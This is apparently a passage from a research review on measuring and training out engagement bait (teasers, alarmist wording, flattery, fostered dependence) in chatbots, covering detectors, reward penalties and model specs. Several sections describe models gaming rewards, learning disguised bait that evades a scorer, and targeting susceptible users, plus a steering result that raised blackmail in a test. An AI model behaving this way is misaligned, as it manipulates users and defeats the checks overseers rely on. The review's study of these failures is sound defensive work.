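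Changing the rubric can matter as much as changing the judge. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots on 19 items, including whether the chatbot's empathy is genuine rather than manipulative and whether it avoids fostering unhealthy emotional dependency. A language model plays a distressed person, and a judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 and must quote evidence.

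The judge scored each conversation with a general rubric and again with a strict one that had five yes-or-no checks per item. On the manipulation item, three conversations averaged 6.3 under the general rubric and 3.3 under the strict one, where they passed 5 of 15 checks. The strict rubric also moved Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 in the overall ranking. A judge can check from a transcript whether the chatbot discouraged someone from calling a friend, but not whether its empathy is "genuine".

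Repeating the test also matters. Each model had only one conversation per item at first, and several low scores disappeared over five more runs. GPT-5.5 still scored low on the manipulation item, averaging 5.2 under the general rubric.

Two psychologists then compared transcripts from two other chatbots without knowing which was which. The judge agreed with one psychologist in 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other in 60% of 15, while the psychologists agreed with each other in 47% of 17. The samples are tiny, and the comparisons measured overall preference rather than manipulation. But if experts agree with each other only about as often as chance, a judge's agreement with any one of them doesn't show that the judge is right.

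In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots and answered yes-or-no questions about each reply they received. One question was whether the reply repeated emotional language "in a way that felt excessive". Another was whether it used language that could raise emotional intensity, such as "catastrophizing, alarmist phrasing". For each question, participants reported both what the reply did and what they would have preferred. Comparing the two answers can show whether a person wanted the alarming language a chatbot used.

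Outsiders predicted these preferences fairly well. Three people achieved 74–81% accuracy on seven conversations, and the study's 11 models achieved 77–83% on the full set. These figures pool 36 questions, so they don't measure how well anyone recognizes alarmist language specifically. The participants' own answers are also an imperfect measure of manipulation, because people may not notice it when it is covert, and some may enjoy being flattered.

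### Paired wording tests

A judge's label doesn't show whether emotional wording earns approval, but researchers can test this by writing two versions of a reply with the same facts, advice and length but different emotional wording, then measuring the difference in reward, choice or continued use. The rewriting study by Bharadwaj's team used this design for flattery. *Syco-bench* has a related test that changes the user's message instead. It presents the same idea as the user's own or as someone else's and measures how much more the model favours the idea when it is the user's.

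To test for emotional arousal, researchers might collect 200 medical questions (the numbers here are invented). Half call for alarm, such as one about a fever after a biopsy, and half don't, such as one about the ordinary wait for results. The researchers would write a calm and a heated answer to each question, and a separate reader would check that both answers contain the same information.

| Measure | Questions that call for alarm | Questions that don't |
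|---|---|---|
| Readers who choose the heated answer | 76% | 40% |
| Average reward of heated minus calm | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Readers who write again after the calm answer | 45% | 30% |
| Readers who write again after the heated answer | 46% | 39% |

Readers chose the heated answer 58% of the time overall, but they preferred it only on questions where alarm was appropriate and disliked it on the rest. The reward model did not capture this distinction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score gap of 0.32 also predicts that readers will choose the heated answer 58% of the time, so it matches people on average while being wrong about both kinds of question.

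Training on this reward at $\beta = 0.1$ would make that error much larger. If 20% of answers about ordinary waits were heated before training, 86% would be afterward, although readers prefer the calm answers 60% to 40%.

The last two rows come from new readers who each saw only one version. After ordinary questions, heat raised the share of readers who wrote again by 9 percentage points, even though people shown both versions preferred the calm one. That combination is a good sign of bait. With 500 readers for each version, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a much smaller study could easily miss the effect.

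Pairing makes the reward comparison much more precise. Rewards vary widely between questions, perhaps with a standard deviation of 3, while the difference between two versions of one answer might have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for a gap of 0.32 is then about 0.24. If the calm and heated answers came from different questions, the margin would be about 0.83, too large to detect the gap.

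Teaser endings need a slightly different pair because they withhold a fact. One version should give the detail about laboratory reports, and the other should only hint at it. If more people reply after the hint, and their replies only ask for the detail, they have spent extra time getting information they could have had at once.

### Emotion and persona directions inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look for manipulation before it appears in the output. A trait often corresponds to a direction among these activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found such directions by running a model under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it, then taking the difference between the average activations. Researchers can then measure how far the model's current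 activations lie along that direction.

Pushing two small open models along the sycophancy direction made their answers more sycophantic, so the direction has a causal effect on behaviour. A model's activation along that direction just before it began to answer also helped predict how sycophantic the answer would be. However, much of that predictive power came from obvious differences between instructions. The measure was less reliable among prompts of the same type, where a developer would need it to find occasional bait.

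Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moving the model towards pleasant emotions such as happiness and love made it more sycophantic, and moving it away from them made it harsher. Moving it towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, while moving it towards calm made blackmail less likely. No single direction can therefore measure manipulation, and a developer who suppressed only the agitated emotions could still have a sycophantic model.

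These readings also produce the same kind of false alarms as word lists. A direction for grief should be active when the model reads about the man's brother, whether the model then consoles the man or baits him. Its value is most informative when the prompt stays the same and only the model's training changes. Developers can also steer along such directions during training, but this changes the model rather than measuring it.

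### What happened to the reader

Outcome measures assess whether the person was better off, which the other instruments try to predict. The simplest is later regret, which researchers measure by asking people a day after the conversation whether they wish they had spent less time on it or had not followed the model's advice. The delay lets a passing mood fade, but people who felt foolish may not answer. Successful flattery may also leave no regret, since the approving replies in the experiments by Cheng's team made people surer they were right.

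Informed approval tests whether people still want a kind of reply once they know how it was designed to influence them. For instance, researchers tell a user that a reply's last line hinted at a detail to get her to write back, then ask whether she would still want replies like that. Most people would presumably accept a condolence even knowing it was written to comfort them. The explanation can suggest an answer, so researchers should describe warm and flat replies equally frankly.

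The app asks at the start how long the person would like to talk, then compares that with how long she stays. If she says 10 minutes and stays for 25, the overrun is 15 minutes. She may have a good reason to stay longer, such as learning that her fever is urgent and needing help to find a clinic. Overruns are evidence of bait if, in a randomized comparison, replies with teasers cause longer overruns than replies without them, and people don't afterwards consider the extra time well spent.

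All three measures are slow and rely on what people say about themselves. Adding a result that doesn't depend on her opinion would help, such as whether she can correctly say when to call her clinic.

### A validation protocol

Researchers should compare a bait detector with human labels before trusting it, whether the detector is a word list, a judge or an internal direction. At least two people should label each reply after reading the whole conversation, without knowing which model wrote the reply or what the detector's result was. They should answer separate questions about arousal, whether the emotion suits the situation, and whether the reply ends by withholding something, because a single question about manipulation wouldn't show why they disagreed.

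The choice of labellers also matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected judgments from 23,404 participants and found that age was the main source of disagreement about which models were better. A panel of young crowdworkers might therefore approve a tone that older patients dislike. Some labellers should also have been in the situation they are judging, such as waiting for a biopsy result.

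Half of the test set should be appropriate emotional replies, such as condolences, congratulations and urgent warnings, matched to the bait in topic, length and arousal. Without them, a detector could score well just by flagging strong feeling. The set should also include calm bait, such as "I'd be so lonely without you", which that kind of detector would miss.

Next, researchers should hold out whole forms of bait when they develop the detector. For example, they could develop it on guilt, fear and flattery, test it on teasers, then repeat the process with another form left out. A developer who penalizes only the known forms may push a model towards unfamiliar ones, as happened with the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained. The test set should also include late turns from long conversations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that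 failures of empathy and ethical guidance became more likely as simulated users grew more emotional.

False alarms need particular attention because bait may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies contain bait, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 180 replies that contain bait and 490 that don't, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. In the teaser audit, all three of the judge's alarms were wrong.

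An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate on one topic. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 harmless replies are about grief or illness, and the detector wrongly flags 200 of them, or 40%. It also flags 290 of the other 9,300, or about 3%. The overall rate is still 5%, but a model trained to avoid being flagged would learn to be cold to bereaved and sick people.

Researchers should therefore report false-positive rates separately for each topic and language. If a detector flags none of 300 appropriate condolences in Spanish, its true false-positive rate on such messages is very probably below 1%. The same result in English would be weak evidence about Spanish, because customs for expressing sympathy differ and translated word lists can miss idioms. Published tests have large gaps in coverage. Chacón Sartori built EMPATH for Mexican Spanish and American English, but the reported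 conversations were all in Spanish. Lubrano and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States. All 11 models they tested were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with mental health diagnoses.

Training can teach a model to exploit errors in even a well-tested detector, so people should label a fresh sample of the model's replies after each round, including replies the detector marked as harmless.

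## Training objectives that penalize engagement bait

Once a bait detector agrees well enough with human labels, a developer can use its score during training to reduce the model's reward for writing bait. Other methods change the feedback the model learns from, or the model's internal activity while it learns.

### Subtracting a penalty

Let $b(x,y)$ be the bait score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, from 0 for no bait to 1 for the most blatant. The simplest objective subtracts this score from the reward:

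$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, b(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes bait. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, an answer with a bait score of 1 needs 0.5 more reward than an answer without bait to do equally well under the objective. The theoretical correction by Shapira and colleagues is a special case in which the penalty is just large enough to return bait to its starting frequency.

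In the biopsy example, 20% of the starting model's answers are heated and raters prefer them 60% to 40%. Suppose every heated answer is bait with a score of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the price has the following effect:

| Price $\lambda$ | Share of baiting answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% |

A penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ does little and a penalty of 0.6 nearly eliminates the bait, so a developer who guesses $\lambda$ could easily miss the useful range. The range also depends on how strong the training is. With weaker training, at $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 0.6 leaves bait in 17% of answers. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can change the reward gap, and the old penalty may then be wrong. In practice, a developer would train several models with different penalties and have people judge each one for bait and helpfulness.

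### Setting a limit

It is often easier to decide how much bait is tolerable than what price to put on it. The constrained form of the objective maximizes a helpfulness reward $r$ while keeping the average bait score below a limit $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\big] \le c$$

The training algorithm then finds the price itself. After each batch of answers, it compares the batch's average bait score $\bar b$ with the limit and updates

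$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar b - c)\}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the limit is 5% and the latest batch averages 12%, the price goes up. If the batch averages 2%, the price comes down, so the model doesn't sacrifice more helpfulness than it has to. In the biopsy example, a 5% limit leads to a price of about 0.56 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 1.96 at $\beta = 1$. Dai and colleagues used an adjustable price of this kind in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where the limit applied to harmful answers.

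A limit on the average rate of bait can miss bait concentrated in one topic or group of users. If a tenth of questions are about health, a model could meet a 5% limit while baiting half of the people who ask them. It could meet a 1% limit while baiting half of the most susceptible 2% of users, the group that the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out. Separate limits for each topic and user group would help, but each requires enough scored answers to estimate the rate for that topic or group.

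The limit also can't sensibly be zero. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a model that never writes bait will still have 5% of its replies flagged. Under a limit of 3%, the penalty would keep rising until the model stopped writing some of the harmless replies that the detector flags, many of which would be condolences and urgent warnings.

### Penalizing only the excess

What the penalty does to condolences depends on how the score treats emotion. Suppose a scorer rates emotional arousal from 0 to 1. It gives a condolence 0.6, which is also the level that suits a bereavement. Someone else has asked when to prune roses, and the model replies:

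> Prune in late winter, just above an outward-facing bud. But one common cut quietly kills more roses than frost ever does. Want to know which?

The scorer gives this reply 0.5, although a question about roses calls for only about 0.1. Write $a$ for the reply's arousal and $a^{*}$ for the fitting level. One possible bait score is simply $a$. Another is the excess over the fitting level, $\max(0,\, a - a^{*})$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are as follows:

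| Reply | Arousal | Fitting level | Penalty on all arousal | Penalty on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gardening teaser | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A penalty on all arousal lowers the condolence's score more than the teaser's. To see what a model would learn, we can compare each reply with a flat alternative whose arousal is 0.1. Suppose raters' approval puts the condolence 0.4 ahead of a flat note and the teaser 0.3 ahead of a plain gardening answer. The penalty on all arousal takes 0.5 more from the condolence than from the flat note, so the flat note ends up 0.1 ahead. The plain gardening answer also ends up 0.1 ahead of the teaser. The model stops writing teasers, but it also becomes cold to the bereaved. If the penalty applies only to the excess arousal, the condolence keeps its full lead and only the teaser falls behind its alternative.

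The second penalty depends on an accurate estimate of the fitting level. If the estimate for a bereavement were 0.3, the condolence would receive a penalty of 0.3. The formula also doesn't penalize replies that are too flat, so it wouldn't correct a model that was already cold. Squaring the difference between $a$ and $a^{*}$ would penalize errors in both directions.

Neither score catches a calm teaser. "There is one more cut worth knowing about. Shall I go on?" might have an arousal of 0.1 and pay nothing. A usable bait score therefore needs a second term for withholding, for example

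$$b = \max(0,\, a - a^{*}) + \mu\, h$$

where $h$ is 1 if the reply ends by hinting at something it should have included and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ sets how much that counts.

### How a model evades the scorer

The training penalty applies only to bait the scorer detects, which may differ from the bait readers see. In the biopsy example, where 20% of answers contain bait, suppose the scorer recognizes it in 19% of all answers and misses it in 1%, perhaps because those answers phrase the hook as medical advice. Suppose also that raters like both kinds equally. With a large penalty weight of $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the recognizable bait almost disappears, but the disguised bait isn't penalized and rises from 1% to 42% of answers.

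The developer would measure a bait score near zero, which would look like a complete success. Increasing the bait penalty further would change nothing, because it doesn't apply to the remaining bait, which is disguised. A stronger KL penalty would help more. At $\beta = 1$, disguised bait reaches only about 2%, though the model would also learn less of everything else that raters value.

A model can learn to evade a filter without intending to. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues evaded its filter because the replies that got past it still earned good ratings.

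Developers can detect evasion by keeping a second scorer out of training, ideally one built on different labels and a different model. If the first scorer's bait scores fall and the second's don't, the model has probably learned to produce bait that the first scorer misses. People can then label the new kind of bait, and the developer can retrain the first scorer on those labels. Each retraining requires another round of human labelling, and the second scorer stops being a useful check once the developer starts choosing models by its results.

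Penalties can help even when the scorer is imperfect, as they did in the courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues. Some of the lost persuasiveness may have been unavoidable, because part of it came from the unacceptable methods.

### Two objectives in news text

News publishers have a similar problem when they want livelier articles without more political slant. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) used 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to May 2021. GPT-4o-mini scored each article from 1 to 10 for how well it would hold readers' attention and for how politically divisive it was. On about 1,000 articles that people also rated, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for slant.

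More engaging articles were also more slanted, even among articles on similar topics. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote every article to be more engaging, the average engagement score rose from 7.68 to 8.99 and the average slant from 5.53 to 5.89. The increase in slant was modest, about 0.15 standard deviations. Rewriting the articles to be less engaging changed slant much more, reducing it to 3.09, but the average engagement score fell to 3.10.

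The three researchers then trained Llama-3-8b, a small open model, with a version of DPO that handles two objectives. Let $r_e$ be the reward for engagement and $r_p$ a reward for low slant, and give them weights $k$ and $1-k$. The tuned model should follow the combined reward $k\,r_e + (1-k)\,r_p$. Write $\Delta r_e$ and $\Delta r_p$ for the differences in these rewards between two versions of an article. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference in how much the tuned model has raised the log-probability of each version above the starting model's. At the optimum,

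$$\beta\,\Delta_\theta = k\,\Delta r_e + (1-k)\,\Delta r_p$$

Solving for $\Delta r_e$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for data in which one version won on engagement:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta_\theta - (1-k)\,\Delta r_p}{k}\right)\right]$$

This is ordinary DPO when $k = 1$. Otherwise, the developer first trains a small reward model for slant, and its scores change how strongly each comparison affects the language model. Suppose one version of an article scores 1 point higher than another on engagement but 1 point lower on low slant. With equal weights, the differences cancel and the model learns no preference between the versions. With $k = 0.8$, the more engaging version leads by 0.6 overall.

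The researchers trained on 80% of the articles and tested on 10%, with Gemini, Claude 3 and human raters judging the results. Ordinary DPO for engagement made the articles more engaging and more slanted. The two-objective model made them more engaging without a significant rise in slant, mainly through features that affect slant a lot but engagement only a little, such as provocative language and balanced perspective. A larger weight on low slant reduced slant further but also reduced engagement somewhat.

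The study by Cheng and colleagues is encouraging for efforts to reduce engagement bait, because it suggests that some of what makes text gripping can be separated from some of what makes it objectionable. But the study measured engagement by judgments of how interesting an article was, not by clicks or return visits. The second objective also did not cover teasers or fear, so a politically neutral article that frightened its readers would have passed. To use the method against bait, a developer would need a second set of comparisons in which people pick the less baiting of two answers. The training takes little compute, but any mistakes in those labels would carry over into the combined loss.

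### Separating a text's effect from its readers

Approval data can also mislead because different people read different texts. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model trained on those ratings could learn that hateful posts please readers in general.

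The same can happen with fear. Suppose a health site offers two articles about biopsies, one calm and one heated, to 1,000 anxious and 1,000 relaxed readers, and each reader opens one.

| | Calm article | Heated article |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious readers who choose it | 200 | 800 |
| Approval among anxious readers | 60% | 55% |
| Relaxed readers who choose it | 800 | 200 |
| Approval among relaxed readers | 20% | 15% |
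| Approval among everyone who chose it | 28% | 47% |
| Approval if all 2,000 had read it | 40% | 35% |

Both groups prefer the calm article, but the heated one gets far more approval in the site's records because anxious people approve of more articles and mostly open the heated one. A model trained on these records would learn to write heated text even though readers prefer calm text.

Random assignment removes this error, since the readers' moods can no longer affect which article they see. Lin and colleagues point out that many existing datasets already have this property, because crowdsourcing platforms assign texts to annotators at random. Their method, causal preference optimization, uses such data to estimate how a different model's texts would do. If $P^R$ is the distribution of texts in the experiment, $P^f$ is the distribution of texts that model $f$ writes and $Y$ is a reader's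 response, the model's expected approval is

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P^R}\left[\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\,Y\right]$$

Each response counts more if the new model would write that text more often than the experiment showed it. Say the experiment shows each article to half of the readers, and the new model would write the heated one 20% of the time. Responses to the heated article then get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and those to the calm one get $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. The estimate is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 35\% + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 40\%$, or 39%. Training adjusts the model to raise this estimate.

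Randomized data are usually scarce, so a second version of the method adds a model $\hat g$ that predicts approval and can learn from ordinary, biased records. The estimate starts from the prediction and corrects it with the experiment:

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P^f}\big[\hat g(X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P^R}\left[\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\,\big(Y - \hat g(X)\big)\right]$$

A predictor trained on the site's records would predict 47% approval for the heated article and 28% for the calm one, giving an estimate of 31.8% for the new model. In the experiment, approval is 12 points lower than predicted for the heated article and 12 points higher for the calm one. The weighted correction is 7.2 points, which brings the estimate back to 39%. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the assignment probabilities or the predictor is right, and in a randomized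 experiment the probabilities are known.

Lin and colleagues report that both versions improved language models more than the comparison methods did, and that the second still performed well when the extra data were badly confounded. The method can't assess kinds of text that never appeared in the experiment, such as a new form of teaser. Its weights can also become extreme for long answers. If a new model makes each of 200 words just 5% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 17,000, and a handful of responses could dominate the estimate.

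Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" too often. Adding a goodbye to randomly chosen replies would have shown whether the word itself caused people to click the heart. Causal preference optimization corrects mistakes about what causes approval, but it doesn't determine whether that approval is worth having. If heated answers do cause people to click the heart, a model trained this way will still learn to write them, guided by a more accurate estimate of their effect.

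### Rewards based on later judgment

Developers can reward something closer to benefit by asking people to rate an answer after they have seen its effects. For example, a woman waiting for a biopsy result might at first be grateful for a hint about a detail that most patients miss. Two days later, after she has slept badly and learned that the detail was trivial, she would probably rate the answer lower.

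In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested a faster form of this idea, called hindsight simulation. In one setting, a chatbot advises shoppers. With ordinary feedback, the shopper rates the advice immediately, which rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes about a product. In hindsight simulation, a language model generates a plausible outcome before the advice is rated, such as the shopper finding that the product lacks a feature she needed. Models trained on hindsight ratings misled people less and served them better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in evaluations with people.

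The method works because the chatbot has less influence over what a rater later observes than over what the rater expects. It suits claims about products, where the outcome is easy to simulate. It is harder to simulate how a frightening answer affects someone's sleep, and a language model that underestimates such effects would approve too much bait.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids the need for a simulator, but it takes time and leaves most conversations without a rating. If 2% of users answer a question the next day, collecting 50,000 ratings takes 2.5 million conversations, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The doubly robust estimate partly helps. A developer can predict the later rating from the conversation, send the follow-up question to a random sample of users, and use their answers to correct the prediction. If the predicted next-day rating for teasers averages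 4.2 out of 5 and the sampled users give them 3.1, the correction subtracts 1.1 points. It does not fix the bias from users who ignore the question.

Later ratings are also biased. Patients may rate the same answers higher after a benign result than after bad news, so ratings have to be compared between people with similar results. People who received flattering advice may also still be happy with it months later.

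Developers can instead estimate long-run satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether people return weeks later. In Chai's live test, this worked better as a commercial target than conversation length. But a patient may also return out of worry, so asking users whether the answer helped is safer than counting visits, although it costs more.

### What developers' written principles say

Penalties and later ratings both need someone to decide what counts as bait or benefit. Large developers now publish such decisions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In March 2026, nine days after the update that reduced teasers in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarized the spec's commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

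That is a promise about how the company trains its models, and outsiders can't check it from a transcript. The word "non-beneficial" is also vague. A long conversation in which someone learns Spanish is presumably beneficial, but one with a lonely person could be either, and the company decides how to measure the difference.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with guilt-tripping them or withholding answers. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

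The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. According to the passage, the model should consider how users might respond after more thought, for instance whether they would regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual view as a decision they have already made. This limit is sensible for hindsight rewards too, since a model trained to maximize predicted later approval might withhold an answer that someone clearly wants because it expects her to be grateful later.

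Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about engagement. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code doesn't have to learn to write it. Claude may also give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. It may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could raise alarm about the biopsy patient's fever but not about her ordinary wait.

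### How a written principle becomes a training signal

A document of principles shapes a model only when it is used in training. In Anthropic's original version of the process, the model writes an answer, critiques it against a principle, rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a language model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices are used to train a reward model, just as human choices would be. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to recall and apply the relevant rules before answering, a technique it calls deliberative alignment.

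Suppose the principle is that an answer should not hint at information it could have given. An LLM judge compares the warm and the baiting biopsy answers and picks the warm one 95% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 2.94 against the bait, while the human raters' 60–40 preference gives a gap of only 0.41 in its favour. With equal weights, the combined reward clearly favours the warm answer. If the principle has only a tenth of the total weight, the combined gap is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 2.94$, or 0.07 in favour of the bait. At $\beta = 0.1$, the baiting share would still rise from 20% to 34%. A mild preference can therefore outweigh a strict rule if the developer gives the rule too little weight, and developers rarely publish the weights.

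Written principles still rely on a scorer, with the weaknesses of any scorer. It may misread a rule, or the model may learn to satisfy only the rule's wording. The wording can also reward the wrong behavior, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when their instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded agreement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so neither the reader nor the model learns from them what to do in hard cases. An example of a teaser about a miracle cure, for instance, would be of little help in judging an ambiguous offer to list questions for the clinic.

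OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and it may lag behind the text, contradict it, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. The company says it treats contradictions as serious bugs and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec, so the Spec is not a fixed standard.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that OpenAI released to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. Newer models comply more, though OpenAI notes that this is partly because it tests older models against newer rules. The scenarios cover as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples of each point, so they could miss engagement bait that appears only late in a conversation or only under a particular system prompt.

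### OpenAI's account of its work on sycophancy

In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Several news reports in October 2026 suggested that OpenAI had made new progress on sycophancy. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* announced that ChatGPT would soon stop being a yes-man, but the figures it gave are these GPT-5 results.

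OpenAI published little new on the subject that autumn. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026, and none of the titles mentions sycophancy. The closest is *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the revised Model Spec. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to make them internalize it. The company had not said what those methods were.

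The older work is more informative about training objectives. In its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. GPT-5 is therefore the most prominent deployed model trained with a penalty like the one at the start of this section. The drop in sycophancy in real use suggests that such penalties work at scale, at least for the trait they target. However, OpenAI changed much else between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and it has not published a comparison with a copy of GPT-5 trained without the penalty.

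A second project addressed emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October 2025. In sensitive conversations, the updated model gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards. One of the new tests, scored by LLM judges, checks for content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model and ran the tests, so the result mainly shows that the model came closer to meeting the company's own standards.

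None of this prevented the teasers that users complained about in March 2026, whatever their cause. A teaser neither praises the user nor claims a relationship, so a model that flatters less and fosters less dependence than its predecessor can still end its answers with clickbait.

Even for sycophancy, the improvement looks better on facts than on personal disputes. In an informal test described in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), GPT-6 kept its correct answers to two factual questions through six challenges. It also blamed the same person in an invented quarrel whichever side told the story. But after the person at fault challenged it twice without adding any facts about the quarrel, it weakened its firm verdict to "only slightly". One chat proves little, but training a model not to give in is easier where the right answer is known.

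### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering changes the model's activations but not the reward. It uses the directions that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found in *Persona Vectors*, such as the one for sycophancy. The developer pushes the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards.

Suppose the model starts with a sycophancy level of 0.2 and the training examples average 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's level to about 0.8. If steering adds 0.6 during training, the model's output already matches the examples' level of sycophancy, so training puts little pressure on the model itself to become more sycophantic. When the developer removes the steering, the level falls back to about 0.2. The model can still learn other things from the examples.

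Chen and colleagues tested steering on two small open models, using training data that induced sycophancy, malice or invented facts. Steering away from the trait after training reduced it, but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Steering towards the trait during training limited the change and did less damage to scores. Steering at several layers worked better than steering at one. The directions used for steering also helped to identify harmful training examples in advance, so a developer could remove them.

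Preference training on live approval may differ from these experiments, which used fixed sets of examples. A model learns a certain amount of flattery from a fixed set, and steering can supply that amount. If a reward keeps rising with flattery, a steered model can still get more reward by flattering more, so the pressure to flatter may never go away. Someone would need to test preventative steering in reinforcement learning before relying on it there.

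The directions may also represent more than the target trait. Anthropic found that pleasant emotions and sycophancy are linked inside Claude, so steering that prevents a model from learning flattery might also prevent it from learning kindness. A teaser ending may have no clear direction of its own, because it depends partly on what the answer leaves out.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Best evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
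|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bait score | GPT-5's lower sycophancy; fewer unacceptable tactics in the courtroom experiments | Tuning the price; repeated human labelling | The model learns bait that the scorer misses |
| Limit on the average score | Safe RLHF, for harmful answers | Scored answers for every topic and user group | Bait concentrates where the average hides it |
| Two-objective preference training | News articles that became livelier without more slant | A second set of comparisons | Traits outside the second objective go unchecked |
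| Causal preference optimization | Better results than other methods on reader ratings, even with confounded extra data | Randomized data; unstable estimates for long answers | It learns bait that really does win approval |
| Later ratings | Less misleading advice after hindsight simulation | Delay and few responses, or a trustworthy simulator | Flattered people stay satisfied |
| Written principles | Large falls in sycophancy and reliance by developers' own measures | Careful wording, examples and judges | Approval outweighs the rule, or the judge misreads it |
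| Preventative steering | Two small models trained on fixed data | Access to activations; a reliable direction | It may suppress warmth, or fail under reinforcement learning |

No experiment has compared these methods on the same model, and most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, slant or false claims. A penalty on withholding looks most promising for teaser endings, because a judge can check whether the answer left out something it should have included. Later ratings look more useful for fear and guilt, since the harm often appears after the conversation. Training can use both, and later ratings from a random sample of users can then show whether the judge has begun to miss something.

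Before adding a penalty, a developer can reduce the weight on whatever signal rewards the bait. This requires no detector that the model could learn to evade. Meta could have avoided the extra goodbyes by leaving the weight on hearts at zero, which would have meant about one fewer heart per 10,000 replies.

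## Keeping emotional tone that fits the situation

Training a model to avoid engagement bait can also make it cold, as a penalty on all emotional arousal would. But keeping the model warm may lead it to soften the truth, because people who want to seem kind often do so, and models learn from what people write.

### Warmth training and accuracy

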